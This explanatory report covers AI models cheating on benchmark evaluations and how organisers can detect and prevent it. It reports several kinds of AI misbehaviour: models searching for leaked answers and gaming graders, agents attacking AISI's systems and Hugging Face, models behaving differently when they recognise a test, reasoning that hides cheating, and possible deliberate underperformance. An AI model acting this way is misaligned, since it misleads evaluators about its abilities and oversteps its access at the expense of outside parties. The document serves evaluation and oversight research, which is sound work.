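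Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a third measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, although no prompt suggested cheating and each task had rules. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's experiment, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5 per cent of tasks at baseline, 30.4 per cent with the standard prompt and 8.7 per cent with the severe one. AISI's figure for GPT-5.4 is between the last two, which is plausible for tests with stated rules, though the tasks were different.

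In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

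Cheating matters more for comparisons because some models do it far more often than others. IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from a Gray Swan tracker ranging from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

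A model's rate also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's tracker and 11 per cent on CheatBench. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a third test, on which Opus 5.5's rate was about 30 per cent. Organisers therefore cannot use a model's rate on one test to correct the scores on another.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

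Organisers who detect every case of cheating still have to decide how to count it, and that decision changed one result more than twentyfold.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was measuring the model's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

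| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend to form its opinion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

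A model's score can depend on how the rules treat cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Counting cheating as failure gives 8/20, or 40 per cent. Counting it as success gives 14/20, or 70 per cent. Excluding the tasks it cheated on gives 8/14, or 57 per cent.

Counting cheating as failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could on Cybench. Counting it as success makes the score too high if the model needed the shortcut. Excluding the tasks is neutral only if the model cheated on a random selection of them. In METR's test, excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, so the interval became too wide to be useful.

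Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a contest, because it gives entrants no reason to leave the behaviour in place. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the results and publish the number of affected tasks, so that readers can recalculate the score. If two models rank differently under different rules, the test has not established which one is better. Rerunning the test with the loopholes closed would be more useful than applying any of the three rules.

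### Closing the loopholes

The simplest remedy is to keep the answers out of the test environment. This prevents solution contamination, which was by far the most common kind of cheating in Dreadnode's baseline. Of the 167 cases, 161 involved web search, so cutting off the internet would presumably have stopped nearly all of them. Answers can also be inside the environment already. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. In software tests, the project's version history may contain the correct fix. Wang and colleagues mention the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the version history, and without them it would have scored about 61 per cent.

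Some tasks need the internet, for instance to install software. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench for this reason, and o3 used it to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair. Organisers can instead supply the necessary software themselves, or write new tasks whose solutions nobody has published.

Removing the answers does not prevent grader gaming, so organisers need to separate the system from the scorer. Zeng and colleagues tested a way to do this automatically. When the agent finishes, a program copies only the expected output files into a new environment that the agent has never had access to, and the scorer runs there. The program identifies these files by checking which ones a correct solution changes.

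Separation still leaves weaknesses in the scorer's own rules, so Zeng and colleagues added a repair loop:

1. A model that can read the scorer's code tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, another model examines the exploit and proposes a repair.
3. A review rejects the repair if it weakens the test or changes the task.
4. The scorer must still accept known honest solutions.
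5. A new model, without hints, must still be able to solve the task honestly.
6. If the repair passes these checks, the loop starts again with the repaired test.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did this work for 102 terminal tasks. Stronger models then attacked the results. These are the shares of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded in cheating when told to:

| What the attacker knew | Original test | After separation | After repairs |
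|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs hardly reduced honest performance. Opus 5 passed the original test in 93.1 per cent of ordinary attempts and the repaired test in 91.2 per cent. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks in steps 3 to 5, the pass rate on the repaired test fell to 71.2 per cent because the repairs rejected good solutions.

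The most worrying result is in the bottom row of the table, where the attacker had read the scorer's code. Separation barely helped against these attacks, and nearly two thirds of them succeeded even after all the repairs. Open benchmarks publish their scoring code so that others can check it, but a model may then find it online. Organisers may have to keep the scorer private while a contest runs and publish it afterwards, as Cruz and Aji propose for the questions in their sealed exam.

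BenchJack's results also support attacking a test before release, but they show that one round of repairs is not enough. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks, and the patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

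Repeated rounds of repair worked better on the four benchmarks that were sounder to begin with. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10 per cent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Another attacker might still find some, as Athalye and Carlini did with the winning defence of 2017. Tests in which the agent and the scorer run in the same place were generally hard to repair because the fault lay in their basic design.

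### Reading the traces

Organisers cannot close a loophole they do not know about, so they also need to audit the traces for cheating that has already happened. Without an audit, METR would have had only the figure of more than 270 hours.

AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working on a task was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in question in 87 per cent of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of it in 40 per cent. An auditor therefore has to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote, although asking the model would take less work.

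Auditing traces for cheating takes a lot of reading. Dreadnode's attempts averaged about 111 messages each, or some 168,000 in total. LLM judges make such an audit practical, but Dreadnode's judge missed cheating in traces of more than 100 messages, so the team added the pattern search and the human review. AISI also reviews traces by hand for its published results and still treats its automatic counts as lower bounds. An audit can bias the comparison between models if it misses cheating more often in one model's traces than in another's, for example because they are longer.

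Organisers can test their auditors by planting tasks that have no honest solution, since any pass must involve cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini used impossible programming tasks. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent. These rates are probably not typical of ordinary tests, because cheating was the only way to pass these tasks.

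### When a model recognises the test

A clean trace shows how a model behaved during the test, but the model may behave differently elsewhere if it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Test items often have features that real requests lack, such as invented company names, unusually tidy instructions or an obvious temptation to misbehave.

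Researchers measure whether a model recognises a test separately from whether it acts on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for recognition inside six models using a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, based on the numbers a model computes while reading it. In every model, the probe's AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer (stage of computation), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

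The probe result is evidence that the models represent test prompts and real ones differently. It does not establish that they recognise the test, because the prompts also differ in subject and style, and a probe could pick up either. It also cannot show whether the difference affects the answers.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well leading models could tell tests from real use, and how easy each benchmark was to recognise. They found that such measurements are easy to get wrong. The examples of real use include answers written by a model, and the choice of that model accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the results, enough to change the ranking. A question that revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could leave another scoring near chance. A low awareness score may therefore reflect only how the researchers asked the question.

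A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a contest if it changes what the model does. A writer on the forum LessWrong, peralice, tested this with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. In one version, peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
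|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Both models were given the same task and the same prompt, but adding one sentence to that prompt doubled the gap between them, from 23 to 46 percentage points. If users never write such a sentence, the 23-point gap better reflects how the models compare in use. Organisers who tested only with the sentence included would overstate the newer model's advantage.

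Giving every system the same test may therefore not put them all in the same situation. At TREC, giving every group the same topics was enough, because no system could tell whether an assessor or a librarian was using it. If only some of the entrants recognise a test, the test measures how those models behave under observation and how the others behave normally. Adding tasks will not correct this bias, because it is the same on every task, and the resulting difference would appear significant in a paired t-test.

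The evidence for this effect is limited to one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.1's small change is also ambiguous. The model's behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested, or the model may have recognised the honeypot without being told, in which case the extra sentence gave it no new information.

Dreadnode's severe prompt included a list of forbidden actions, a threat of failure and a statement that somebody was monitoring the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped cheating completely when given this prompt, but the experiment cannot show which part made the difference.

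*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether its behaviour fits its developer's intentions). The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator did not trust the results.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call strategic underperformance or sandbagging. In an ordinary contest this would only lower its ranking. The risk is greater in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, where a developer or government may conclude from a low score that a model needs fewer restrictions.

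CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a finding by AISI that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. As with the audits of benchmarks, this does not show that models do so unprompted.

Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR checked whether the model underperformed without being prompted to. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating, so the method could detect at least some misbehaviour. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had trained and tested the model.

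AISI's later results make this kind of evidence less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40 per cent of cases, so a future model's reasoning might also omit a decision to underperform. METR itself warned in 2026 that if later models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Deliberate underperformance is also harder to find than cheating because the trace looks like an ordinary failure. If a model searches for the answer, the search is visible in the trace, but an auditor who sees a mistake has to work out whether the model could have avoided it.

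A blind exercise is the fairest way to test a method for detecting hidden abilities. One team takes, say, ten models and trains five of them to hide an ability. A second team, which does not know which five, has to identify them. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so a random guess would identify all five only 0.4 per cent of the time and would find 2.5 of them on average. Without the untouched models, a method that flagged every weak model would look perfect. A good result would apply only to the kind of underperformance that the first team had trained, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might hide its ability differently.

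### Making tests harder to recognise

Organisers can counter evaluation awareness by making test items more realistic, because a model that cannot distinguish them from real requests cannot behave differently on them. Before a contest, organisers can use EvalDetectBench to measure how easily models recognise each item as a test, then replace the most obvious ones. It works with any test built for Inspect, a common software framework for evaluations.

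The evidence that making test items less recognisable improves results is weaker than the evidence for separating the scorer or auditing traces. Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise benchmarks, but did not show that less recognisable items produce more accurate scores.

peralice's other results suggest that they might. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no attempts on most of the honeypots in the benchmark. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, it took advantage of the flaw. One explanation is that it recognised the honeypots as traps, although one ordinary task is very little to go on. It may simply find some kinds of shortcut more acceptable than others.

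Realism also conflicts with some of the other precautions. Agents in ordinary use usually have internet access and are seldom told that cheating means automatic failure, so a test that blocks access and gives this warning is easier to recognise. Organisers who want to measure ability should accept this and close every loophole. To find out whether a model cheats when it can, they have to leave some loopholes open, watch what it does, and prevent it from reaching systems outside the test.
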